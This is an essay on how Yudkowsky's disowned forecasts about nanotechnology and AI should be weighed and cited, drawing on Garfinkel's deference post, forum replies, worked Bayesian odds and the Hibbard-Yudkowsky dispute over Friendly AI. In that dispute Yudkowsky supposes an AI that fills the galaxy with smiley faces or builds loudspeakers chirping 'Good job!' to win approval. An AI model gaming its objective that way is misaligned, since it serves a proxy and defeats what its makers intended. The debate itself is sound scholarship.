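In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction by misaligned AI as virtually certain. It alarmed many people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suspected that many of them were taking the essay on trust. In June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, arguing that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

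Garfinkel mostly examined Yudkowsky's record rather than the arguments about AI. He gave six examples and warned that he had cherry-picked them. Two are forecasts from the years that Yudkowsky's blanket notices cover, and Garfinkel considered both fairly clear failures. Three are later arguments about AI that he thought overconfident. The sixth is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failures into account. Much of the quarrel that followed was about whether a critic may still use forecasts that their author has disowned.

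### The two forecasts

The nanotechnology forecast comes from a passage that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, according to Garfinkel. Yudkowsky pointed out that machines could already turn any DNA sequence into a protein and put single atoms wherever an operator wanted them. He thought engineers mainly lacked information, and that 100 kilobytes from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that gave us nanotechnology overnight. He remembered a graph showing that the smallest things people could manipulate would reach the scale of atoms around 2035, but he thought newer experiments had overtaken it. He believed Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, was now suggesting 2013. Yudkowsky himself guessed "no later than 2010".

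Yudkowsky considered deliberate misuse virtually certain, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel summarised this as a prediction of human extinction by default. That fairly describes the outcome Yudkowsky expected without superintelligence, but he also thought there might be repeated cycles of war and recovery first.

At least part of the passage dates from 1999, because it mentions experiments from that year. One commenter thought it went back to 1996, when Yudkowsky was about seventeen. That would fit *Staring into the Singularity*, which he kept revising for years.

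The forecast about AI evidently comes from the Singularity Institute, since it refers to "our final-stage AI". According to the forecast, this AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel dated the forecast to 2001, and a commenter guessed 2000. Garfinkel quoted only the dates. The commenter supplied the next sentence, which describes the estimate as "only a guess" and as heavily dependent on funding. Anyone who uses the forecast as an example of overconfidence should quote that sentence too.

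Yudkowsky himself later quoted another of his forecasts from 1999. Together with the target in *The Plan to Singularity*, that makes four sets of dates from about two years:

| Text | Dates | How he described them |
|---|---|---|
| Passage last updated in 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | "My own guess" |
| Another text of 1999 | Seed AI in 2020, nanotechnological war before 2015 | "The most realistic estimate" |
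| *The Plan to Singularity*, January 2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | A target |
| Institute's estimate, 2000 or 2001 | Transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "Only a guess" |

None of this happened on time. But the dates for AI differ by a decade or more, so a critic who picks the earliest will judge Yudkowsky's record more harshly than a defender who picks the latest. The shift from 2020 to about 2009 also fits what he wrote in September 2000, that a seed AI would be easier to build than he had thought. If the institute's estimate dates from after that, he probably brought his forecast forward because of a theory he later disowned.

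How much the miss counts against him depends on how sure he was. The commenter thought that "between 2005 and 2020" sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss three in ten of his 70% ranges but only one in ten of his 90% ranges, so the miss is a much weaker sign of overconfidence if Yudkowsky meant a 70% range. He gave no percentage, and we can't recover one from his wording.

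### What the disavowal does not address

Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had discussed mistakes from early in his intellectual life and had disowned his work from before 2003. But Garfinkel read the essays about those mistakes as explaining why Yudkowsky had taken so long to fear AI. In this reading, Yudkowsky mainly faulted his old plan to build an AI for ignoring how hard and how important it was to make the AI safe. He did not ask why he had expected nanotechnology by 2010, or why he had thought that a handful of people could build a superhuman AI in about the same time.

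Yudkowsky's 2008 posts support this reading, because he hardly mentions his target years in them. A reader could accept everything in the disavowal and still not know whether he had become more careful about predicting technology.

Garfinkel's case is slightly too strong, because Yudkowsky did concede that the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* was no use for building an AI from scratch, which is an admission that a technical approach had failed. But Garfinkel could have made more of another text he quoted, which he dated to about 2005. In it, Yudkowsky described the people he wanted to hire and wrote that the institute would use a deeper successor to that theory, so it might need only a few people, provided they were brilliant. Neither blanket notice covers texts from as late as 2005, so a critic could begin to show that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights without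 using any disowned text, although the 2005 text gives no date for success.

The commenter who wrote the longest critical reply to Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky still believes the three disputed arguments about AI, so he would be lying if he listed them among his mistakes. A critic can say he is wrong about them, but can't also complain that he changed his mind without admitting it. This seems right, and it means the complaint about unacknowledged errors rests on the two early forecasts, which come from the period he has disowned.

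### The comparison with school essays

The same commenter compared Garfinkel's use of the 1999 forecast to digging up someone's old school essays and criticising their views on communism. When he was at school, he had himself believed that the American economy would collapse because the government was building a global surveillance state, and that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode within the year. He was not ashamed of these opinions, because he had been young and trying to make sense of the world. He was sure he could find worse ones from every leading figure in effective altruism.

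He also argued that critics could attack Yudkowsky for these opinions only because he was honest enough to write them down. Most people's early mistakes are forgotten, and a community that punishes those who leave a record will teach its members not to leave one. Another commenter similarly argued that people who try risky projects are less likely to try again if everyone interprets their later arguments in light of one failure. Both arguments are about how criticism affects future authors, so they don't show that the old forecasts are uninformative. A reader who accepts both arguments could still privately lower their opinion of the forecaster.

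Someone else in the thread pointed out that Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999, the age of an American third-year university student, which weakens the comparison with school. The commenter who made the comparison admitted that he had mixed up the American and German school systems, because he was still at school himself at nineteen.

Garfinkel had already mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice in the post and conceded that it might be unfair to bring up such an old example. He kept it because Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about nanotechnology and was active among people who discussed it, and because it was unclear when Yudkowsky gave up the belief. Garfinkel also knew many people in their early twenties, and expected the way they thought to be a fair guide to how they would think later, even if the quality of their thinking improved.

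Garfinkel's main reason for counting the old forecast was that it resembled the new one. In both, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon destroy humanity. Garfinkel added in a later comment that people don't act on ordinary school essays, whereas Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years working on the danger.

Other people thought this last point counted in Yudkowsky's favour. One argued that someone who believes the world is in danger deserves more respect for acting than for doing nothing. The commenter who had compared the forecast to a school essay said he too had spent much of his teens on his fears, helping to found a workshop for privacy-minded programmers. He thought the main difference between them was that Yudkowsky had been taught at home and was used to doing things on his own.

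These are good replies if the question is about character. But acting on a forecast shows that the author took it seriously, so the forecast reveals much more about how he reasons when the stakes are high than an idle remark about nuclear power would. The school comparison therefore weakens the evidence from 1999 mainly because of the time that had passed, since Yudkowsky was in his early forties when Garfinkel wrote.

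### Whether he had learned from the mistakes

The defenders' other main argument was that Yudkowsky had explicitly disowned these views, on his website and in many other places. Someone answered that this was irrelevant, because a disavowal "doesn't erase a bad prediction from your track record". The reply was that the author's response to the failure matters. If Yudkowsky had said he was just unlucky and would make the same forecast again on the same evidence, everyone would trust him less. By the same logic, an author who visibly learns from a mistake should gain some trust.

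Garfinkel accepted the principle and asked for evidence. He had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky said he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone soon, had been wrong, and had applied the lesson to his AI forecasts. He hadn't found one, but said he might have missed it because Yudkowsky had written so much.

The defender then produced a dialogue that Yudkowsky had already published. In it, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the institute, hints that a certain "teenaged futurist", meaning Yudkowsky, once made his own predictions about AI. Yudkowsky agrees that it would be fair to acknowledge them somehow. An invented opponent hears the 1999 forecast, which put seed AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015, and concludes that the young man must have a deep character defect of a kind that people almost never outgrow. Yudkowsky replies that almost nobody was putting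 probability distributions on such things in 1999, and that holding a nineteen-year-old of that time to later standards is unreasonable. He adds that the young man kept a promising future partly because he was willing to be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

The defender read this as a straightforward admission of error. It does come close to an itemised retraction, since Yudkowsky names the forecast, says it was wrong and gives a reason. He had also anticipated Garfinkel's argument by describing an opponent who takes one bad forecast as proof of a permanent flaw.

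Yudkowsky's reason is less convincing. Another commenter pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Hanson joined the discussion of the Singularity on the Extropians' list in 1998, so Yudkowsky could have encountered the idea of attaching numbers to forecasts at the time. A distribution would not have solved the problem anyway, because, as Yudkowsky says in the dialogue, people with poor judgement can hide behind wide ranges centred on the same bad guess. He does not explain why his guess about nanotechnology was bad, or whether the same habit of thought might affect his forecasts about AI, which is what Garfinkel had wanted to know. Garfinkel contrasted him with Holden Karnofsky, who had dismissed AI risk, came to take it seriously, and wrote about why he had dismissed it.

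One participant thought that the age of the forecasts was a good reason to discount them, but that "he has disavowed these predictions after seeing they were false" was a bad one. An author gains little credit for rejecting a forecast that has already failed. This objection applies to the dialogue, where Yudkowsky admits a specific error only after the date for nanotechnological war had passed. But he had probably posted both blanket notices by 2008, before the 2010 date for nanotechnology and well before the end of the range for AI, so he withdrew his general endorsement while the forecasts could still have come true.

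### His opinion of other people in the field

According to another reply in his defence, the young Yudkowsky's forecasts were so bold because he had a low opinion of business and scientific elites in general and of AI research in particular. He saw the field as closer to nutrition science than to chemistry. If few capable people are working on a problem, it is less surprising to think that a newcomer could make fast progress, just as it is easier to beat a small, neglected market than a large, competitive one.

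The commenter quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky described how this had misled him. As a young man he had compared himself with other people who said they would build a general AI, and he "ended up way too impressed with myself". He wrote that he should have compared himself with the best people in mainstream AI. One would-be builder of general AI he later met, the head of a corporate project with far more money and experience than he had, was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody has to pass a test before starting such a project, and that the difficulty of the problem drives away those who understand it best.

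This explanation answers Garfinkel better than the blanket notices do, because Yudkowsky names a cause of his overconfidence and says how he would correct it. It also suggests that his AI forecast may have depended on a particular mistaken belief, which he later revised, rather than on a general taste for dramatic predictions. It doesn't explain his nanotechnology forecast, though. He didn't expect to build nanotechnology himself, and he thought it was coming soon because other people were making such good progress.

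### Originality and calibration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that Garfinkel's post measured the wrong thing. Ngo thought good calibration, meaning that the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, was much less important than coming up with the right ideas. Most experts have no embarrassing record in this area because they never made any large claims, and in a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Yudkowsky had helped to invent the arguments that other people were now assessing, and Ngo added that hindsight makes it easy to underestimate how hard this was. Many in effective altruism had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo found this shift more persuasive than anything on Garfinkel's list.

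Ngo also warned that counting past errors favours people who say little. It also favours those who report a cautious average of everyone's opinions over those who state what their own reasoning implies. Readers who defer to the cautious ones may end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to someone else.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's originality is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He did not dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker. But most people in the movement already took AI risk seriously, and they now had to decide whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

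He also doubted that being early shows good judgement about probabilities. He imagined someone who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their own estimates, though they stay closer to zero than to 50%. This shift towards the forecaster's view doesn't show that 50% was right, and the forecaster may have been early because he was too confident.

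Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how much the number can matter. If somebody is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, then work to prevent extinction by a pandemic is worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be without the risk from AI. For somebody who puts that risk below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Shah had the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. At 95%, the work keeps a twentieth of its value, still only a tenth of what it keeps at 50%.

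Ngo answered with a calculation. In his example, an organisation is useful only if Yudkowsky's main claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and Ngo thinks is 10% likely. A reader who knows that Yudkowsky is overconfident could halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, with 70% for Ngo's. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. That is twice Ngo's estimate, and Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding what to fund. Shah objected that nobody should compare projects just by how likely their supporters are to be right, because one project can be thousands of times more valuable than another.

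Readers deciding which arguments to study have little reason to care that Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology in 1999, since they can judge the arguments directly. His earlier predictions matter more to readers who can't do that and plan to adopt his probability or something near it, and they have good reason to ask how those predictions turned out. Garfinkel was writing mainly for this second group. Ngo's objection is strongest against readers who took Garfinkel's post as a reason to ignore Yudkowsky altogether, which Garfinkel had not recommended.

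### How Garfinkel found his examples

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long comment on what he would change and linked to it from the top of the post. He would either defend his conclusion about deference properly, or drop it and present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also explain how he had chosen his examples, and state more clearly why he objected to early confidence in a sudden leap in AI ability. Finally, he would qualify or remove an example about "coherence arguments", because two commenters had shown him a more charitable way to read Yudkowsky's use of them. These arguments use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AIs will behave.

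His account of how he chose the examples is the most useful of these for weighing the evidence. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn about the history of the movement. He got the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong. Yet he kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. When "Death with Dignity" appeared, he decided to write about the other side of that record and used the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he couldn't show they were typical, so he labelled them cherry-picked.

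Garfinkel still thought the record pointed to a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One commenter objected to his phrase "at each stage" of Yudkowsky's career, since both clear failures came from the same very early stage. That is true, but Garfinkel partly answered it in another comment, where he pointed out that forecasts about far-reaching technologies take decades to test, so the old ones are usually the only ones with a clear result. In a case like this, excluding everything an author has disowned would remove most of the forecasts that anyone can score.

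### The argument in numbers

An invented example shows how much an old forecast might count. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that an author is prone to overconfident forecasts, then finds an old text containing a wild forecast. If the reader judges such a text three times as likely to come from a prone author as from anyone else, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Now the reader finds a blanket notice. An author may post one because he is embarrassed by his youth, or because he is busy, whether or not he is prone to overconfidence. If the notice is equally likely in both cases, the figure stays at 75%. An itemised retraction of the forecast would be more informative. If 20% of prone authors would write one and 50% of other authors would, the reader multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4:

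| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability that the author is prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The old forecast | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The forecast and a blanket notice | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The forecast and an itemised retraction | 0.4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

How a critic looks for evidence can matter as much as the retraction. Suppose that 30% of a prone author's texts contain a wild forecast, compared with 10% of anyone else's, which gives the same ratio of three. If the critic picked one text at random and found a wild forecast, the reader would be right to put the probability that the author is prone at 75%. Suppose instead that the critic read sixteen texts and reported only that he had found such a forecast. Assuming the texts are independent, he had a 99.7% chance of finding at least one if the author was prone, and an 81% chance if the author was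 not. The ratio is then only about 1.2, and the probability is 55%.

The reader learns much more if the critic says how many texts he read and how many contained wild forecasts. An author prone to wild forecasts would have produced about five in sixteen texts, and another author one or two. If the critic found exactly two, the probability that the author is prone to them falls to about 21%, even though the same two forecasts would look damning in a list of failures. So it matters that Garfinkel did not survey Yudkowsky's predictions as a whole. He said in the post that he expected a fuller survey to make a better impression.

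The calculation is too simple. It treats proneness to overconfidence as fixed, although people change between twenty and forty. If there is an even chance that an author's habits at twenty reveal nothing about his habits now, the 75% falls to 62.5%. Yudkowsky's two mistaken forecasts are also only partly independent evidence, since he wanted to build an AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology soon. The calculation also ignores the date of a retraction. A retraction published before the deadline is better evidence of learning than one published after everybody can see that the forecast was wrong.

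Yudkowsky's case falls between the last two rows of the table. His blanket notices should barely change the reader's figure. The dialogue and the essay about other AI researchers should lower it somewhat, because in them he admits that a particular forecast was wrong and identifies one reason for his overconfidence. They should lower it less than a full itemised retraction would, because he doesn't explain the mistake about nanotechnology in either. The final figure describes Yudkowsky's tendency to overstate his case, and an overconfident author may still be right that AI is dangerous.

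### How people have used the argument since

People were still linking to Garfinkel's post more than three years later. In December 2025, Reflective Altruism, a blog critical of effective altruism, linked to it in the introduction to a series on how people in the movement form and justify their beliefs. In January 2026, an EA Forum commenter linked to it under a post about an OpenAI model's low score on a reasoning test.

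Critics have also pointed to changes of mind that no notice covers. In another exchange on the forum, one of them complained that Yudkowsky had quietly dropped his doubts about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used in today's AI systems, around 2015 to 2017. His disowning of his early work doesn't answer this charge, because the charge concerns a change long after 2002. If the critic is right, that change would be better evidence of how Yudkowsky handles his mistakes now than anything from 1999.

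Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an unsigned page that tallies his predictions, takes the opposite view and credits him with acknowledged updates on deep learning. It lists his nanotechnology timelines and a forecast of the Singularity by 2021 among his clear early errors. Neither of the forecasts Garfinkel quoted gives that year, so a reader would need to find the original text before repeating it. The page also counts Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, about how suddenly AI would improve, as vindicating his views on how well AI would generalise. Garfinkel had used the same debate as an example of overconfidence, because Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement making the breakthrough with little computing power.

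## Quoting and citing a disowned document

The quarrel over Garfinkel's post was partly about a missing sentence, the one that called the institute's AI forecast only a guess. Disowned texts are especially easy to misquote like this, because their readers rarely know the document and may not know that its author has dropped it. A fair citation gives them:

- the version and its date, with the date of first publication if that is different
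- the copy used, such as a mirror, an archived page or a later PDF
- the kind of text, since people write emails less carefully than papers
- the past tense, for what the author wrote then
- any later notice, with its date and scope
- whether that notice covers the quoted claim

This is too much for one sentence. The main text needs to give the date, use the past tense and mention the notice. The rest can go in a note.

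### A faulty sentence and its correction

Someone who had skimmed *The Plan to Singularity* might write:

> Yudkowsky predicts that superintelligence will arrive by 2010, and possibly as early as 2005 (*The Plan to Singularity*, 2001).

The present tense is wrong, and so is the year. The widely copied version was last modified in 2001, but the plan came out in January 2000. The reader also learns nothing of the notices. The worst mistake is "predicts", because Yudkowsky called the plan an "interventionist timeline" and explained that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. A better version would be:

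In *The Plan to Singularity*, first published in January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the target date for the Singularity "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable". He called this "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for reaching it before more destructive technologies arrived. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

In the note, the writer would add that the quotation comes from a mirror of version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001. The writer would also explain that Yudkowsky withdrew other parts of the plan in September 2000 but not the target, and that his later notice covers the whole document but gives no reason. The writer would need an earlier copy to claim that Yudkowsky used exactly these words in January 2000.

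A critic can still use the corrected sentence to argue that planning to build a superintelligence within ten years was wildly overconfident. A defender can reply that, in the same paragraph, he thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would develop at a more relaxed pace. Both arguments are about something he wrote, unlike an argument about the first sentence. In his introduction, he also asked anyone reading long after 2000 to "appreciate the historical context", so he expected the plan to age.

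### When the target of a criticism is withdrawn

Bill Hibbard posted his critique of the institute's guidelines, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), to two mailing lists. He cited his sources carefully, giving web addresses for the three documents he was criticising: the guidelines, a summary of design features, and *Creating Friendly AI*. He also gave section numbers, but they don't match the PDF of *Creating Friendly AI* now in circulation. The definition of Friendliness, which he cites as section 3.4.4, is section 5.6.3 in the PDF, titled "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". Anyone citing *Creating Friendly AI* today should give section titles as well as numbers.

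The first of Hibbard's four objections was political. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the decisions would be made by corporations and governments, not researchers, because they would own the five-billion-dollar computers running the most powerful AIs. He expected them to build in their own values of profit or of political and military power. He thought only a public movement could prevent this, by forcing governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

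His second objection was that the guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. The third was that only a superintelligence could work out what Friendliness meant, because it would have to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what is personal. The institute had left it to the programmers to choose the AI's values before that point. Finally, he thought the institute had a poor model of intelligence, which relied on Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities in light of evidence) and neglected learning from experience and reward.

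A year later Yudkowsky replaced the definition of Friendliness with the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, went back over his objections to see which of them still applied:

| Objection of 2003 | Hibbard's view in December 2005 |
|---|---|
| The institute ignores politics | Still applies |
| Key terms have no definition | Answered, because the new theory doesn't rely on them |
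| Nobody has specified the AI's values before it becomes superintelligent | Still applies |
| The model of intelligence is wrong | Still applies in another form, because the theory treats prediction as a special feature of Friendliness when any intelligent system has to predict |

Hibbard also raised a new version of the political objection. In the 2004 theory, an AI that could not work out what humanity wanted might decline to go further. Hibbard asked how this would stop other people from building a superintelligence another way. He expected the American government to take over any small group that came close. As a precedent, he cited George Davida, a computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, in Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he publicised his work.

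Withdrawing a text answers an objection only if the replacement avoids the fault. The complaint about undefined terms is now of historical interest, and repeating it against the 2004 theory would mean attacking a position the institute had left. The political complaint still applied after the theory changed. The worldwide moratorium Yudkowsky called for in 2023 would require far more government enforcement than Hibbard had asked for, although Yudkowsky wanted it to prevent extinction and Hibbard mainly wanted to stop powerful organisations from serving themselves.

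The note Hibbard later put at the top of his 2003 critique has the same weakness as many of Yudkowsky's notices. In it, he directs readers to the newer critique without telling them that one of the four objections is out of date.

### Hibbard objects to being quoted

In June 2006 their roles were reversed. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that used a passage from a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces.

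In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with somebody else's failed neural network, assumed that the idea would be badly implemented, and criticised an old idea that Hibbard had since replaced. In Hibbard's 2004 version, the AI would never stop learning what counts as human happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned.

Yudkowsky answered the next day by considering how he would want critics to treat *Creating Friendly AI*. He had published it and accepted that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do", though he wouldn't like to see it quoted as one. He said he could not justly stop anyone from quoting it, but he would ask critics to make clear that he no longer held its ideas, and he would be "rightly offended" if they implied that it was still his approach.

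This rule is sensible, and it carries some weight because it applies to its author too. It allows Garfinkel's use of the old forecasts, since Garfinkel mentioned the disavowal, but it would not allow the faulty sentence about 2010.

Yudkowsky also explained that he had picked a journal article because the editors had asked him to quote named people, and he thought it unfair to hold emails written in half an hour to the standard of a published paper. His own mailing list messages, including the ones in this exchange, deserve the same allowance.

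Asked to specify which ideas he was repudiating, Hibbard withdrew one claim, that an AI's recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, though he wasn't sure that this design was bound to fail. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had quoted the passage making this claim. He still believed that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, was critical to intelligence, and that the basic value should be people's collective long-term happiness.

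### Whether the newer idea was better

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the quotation because he thought the 2004 version had the same flaw. He argued that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human one, but that this ability would not ensure it sorted them as the programmers wished. In his example, the AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The categories "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen examples, so the examples don't settle where a smiley face belongs, and a more powerful computer has no more information about it. An AI that sought people's agreement could go wrong in a similar way, by making tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Good job!"

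Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do if agreeing with them reinforced its learning. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, because the example depends on an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

Yudkowsky has a good answer to the charge of contradiction, because the AI in his example correctly recognizes what it is looking at. But he had only sketched why continued learning from people would also fail. Hibbard had a strong argument about quotation. He wrote that if both versions shared the flaw, Yudkowsky should quote the newer one, which would be fairer and would show Yudkowsky's own argument at its strongest. Yudkowsky refused because he could find no paragraph in the later paper that would make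 as much sense to an outsider.

The 31 August draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) kept the quotation and added a footnote. In it, Yudkowsky linked to Hibbard's reply and his own, reported that the 2004 proposal had superseded the one from 2001, and described the newer system in a sentence. Hibbard would still have preferred a quotation from 2004, but he had said he appreciated the offer of a footnote.

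The footnote contains most of what a fair citation needs. But "superseded" is slightly too weak, because it suggests only that a newer version exists, while Hibbard had written that he repudiated the quoted idea. Many readers will also miss the footnote because they don't read the notes. Hibbard later wrote *The error in my 2001 VisFiles column* (2012), apparently about the same article. Readers can see from the title alone which text is at fault and that its author admits the error.

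### What Yudkowsky still accepted in 2006

The exchange also explains what Yudkowsky had given up in *Creating Friendly AI* better than either of his blanket notices does. Hibbard had remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in it. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2006 that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a derivation of a standard result about the value of information. He added that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, because it is much easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

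His June 2006 email fills the gap that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* left about the rest of the design. External reference semantics, anchors and causal validity semantics are all positive proposals, so by then he apparently no longer thought that any of them was right. His account of why an AI need not resent its makers is mostly a criticism of other people's assumptions, so it may be among the parts he kept. He was answering from memory and didn't go through the proposals one by one, and a writer who cites the email should say so. It is still the best evidence that he had abandoned the architecture, and someone who looked for notices only on his web pages would miss it.

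When he announced the draft chapter, Yudkowsky also called it the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect any links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. That makes sense for links that recommend something to read. But redirecting a footnote that supports a claim about 2001 would send readers to a text written five years later, after Yudkowsky had changed his mind. The institute was slow to follow the request in its own FAQ.

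### Citing an old text with approval

While defending his use of the 2001 passage, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard whether he would have objected if it had been quoted in praise. Writers can ask themselves the same question. Someone who credits *Creating Friendly AI* with an early warning about deceptive AI can't reasonably complain when a critic quotes a confident passage from a few pages later. Both should give the reader the same information about the notice.

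Sympathetic writers often cite a disowned document without saying that its author disowned it. Sotala, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, with Yampolskiy in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They cite five works on how AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, including Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). They don't mention there that he had disowned it, although the web address in their reference list includes the word "obsolete".

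The omission does little harm, because Yudkowsky still believed a sudden leap was possible and the survey also cites his later works. But a reader can't tell from the citation whether the survey cites the essay as the origin of the idea or as support for it. The essay is reasonable evidence of the idea's origin but poor support for it, since Yudkowsky had stopped vouching for the essay. It is also doubtful that the surviving text dates from 1996.

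Critics who write about the history of these ideas have a stronger reason to use disowned texts. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) asked how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research. Their paper is about the values that motivate this goal, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The paper's subtitle links those values to eugenics. TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism. According to a summary by Globaia, the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and not everyone associated with them holds all the views described.

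A message to the Extropians' list from the 1990s is good evidence for a claim about the movement's ideas, whatever its author thinks now, because a movement can keep an idea after the person who introduced it has dropped it. When a writer uses the same message to show what its living author believes, it becomes essential to cite the notice declaring the message obsolete.

### The comparison with retracted papers

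Scientific journals have formal procedures for this, even for small mistakes. A few months after publishing Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, *Physica Scripta* issued a separate, dated correction to parts of the survey's reference list. The copy now in circulation includes the correction at the front.

Retraction is the most serious of these procedures. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, recommends that a retraction notice identify the paper, state who is retracting it and why, be free to read, and be linked to the paper. Yudkowsky's blanket notices are free to read and show who wrote them, but they meet little of the rest of this standard.

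Even when a journal formally retracts a paper, researchers who later cite it often don't mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. If scientists overlook notices that journals publish for them, historians and critics will easily overlook one on a personal homepage.

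The comparison with retraction is limited, because Yudkowsky changed his mind about his essays, whereas nobody has found them fraudulent and no editor has investigated them and declared their results invalid. A historian who cites *Creating Friendly AI* usually wants to show what Yudkowsky thought in 2001, and it is still good evidence of that, while a biologist who cites a retracted paper usually wants to rely on its findings, which is what a retraction is meant to prevent. An engineer who cites *Creating Friendly AI* to support a design is closer to the biologist, because Yudkowsky no longer thinks the design would work.

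No journal keeps a permanent record of these essays' status, so anyone who cites a notice declaring one obsolete should save a dated copy of the notice.
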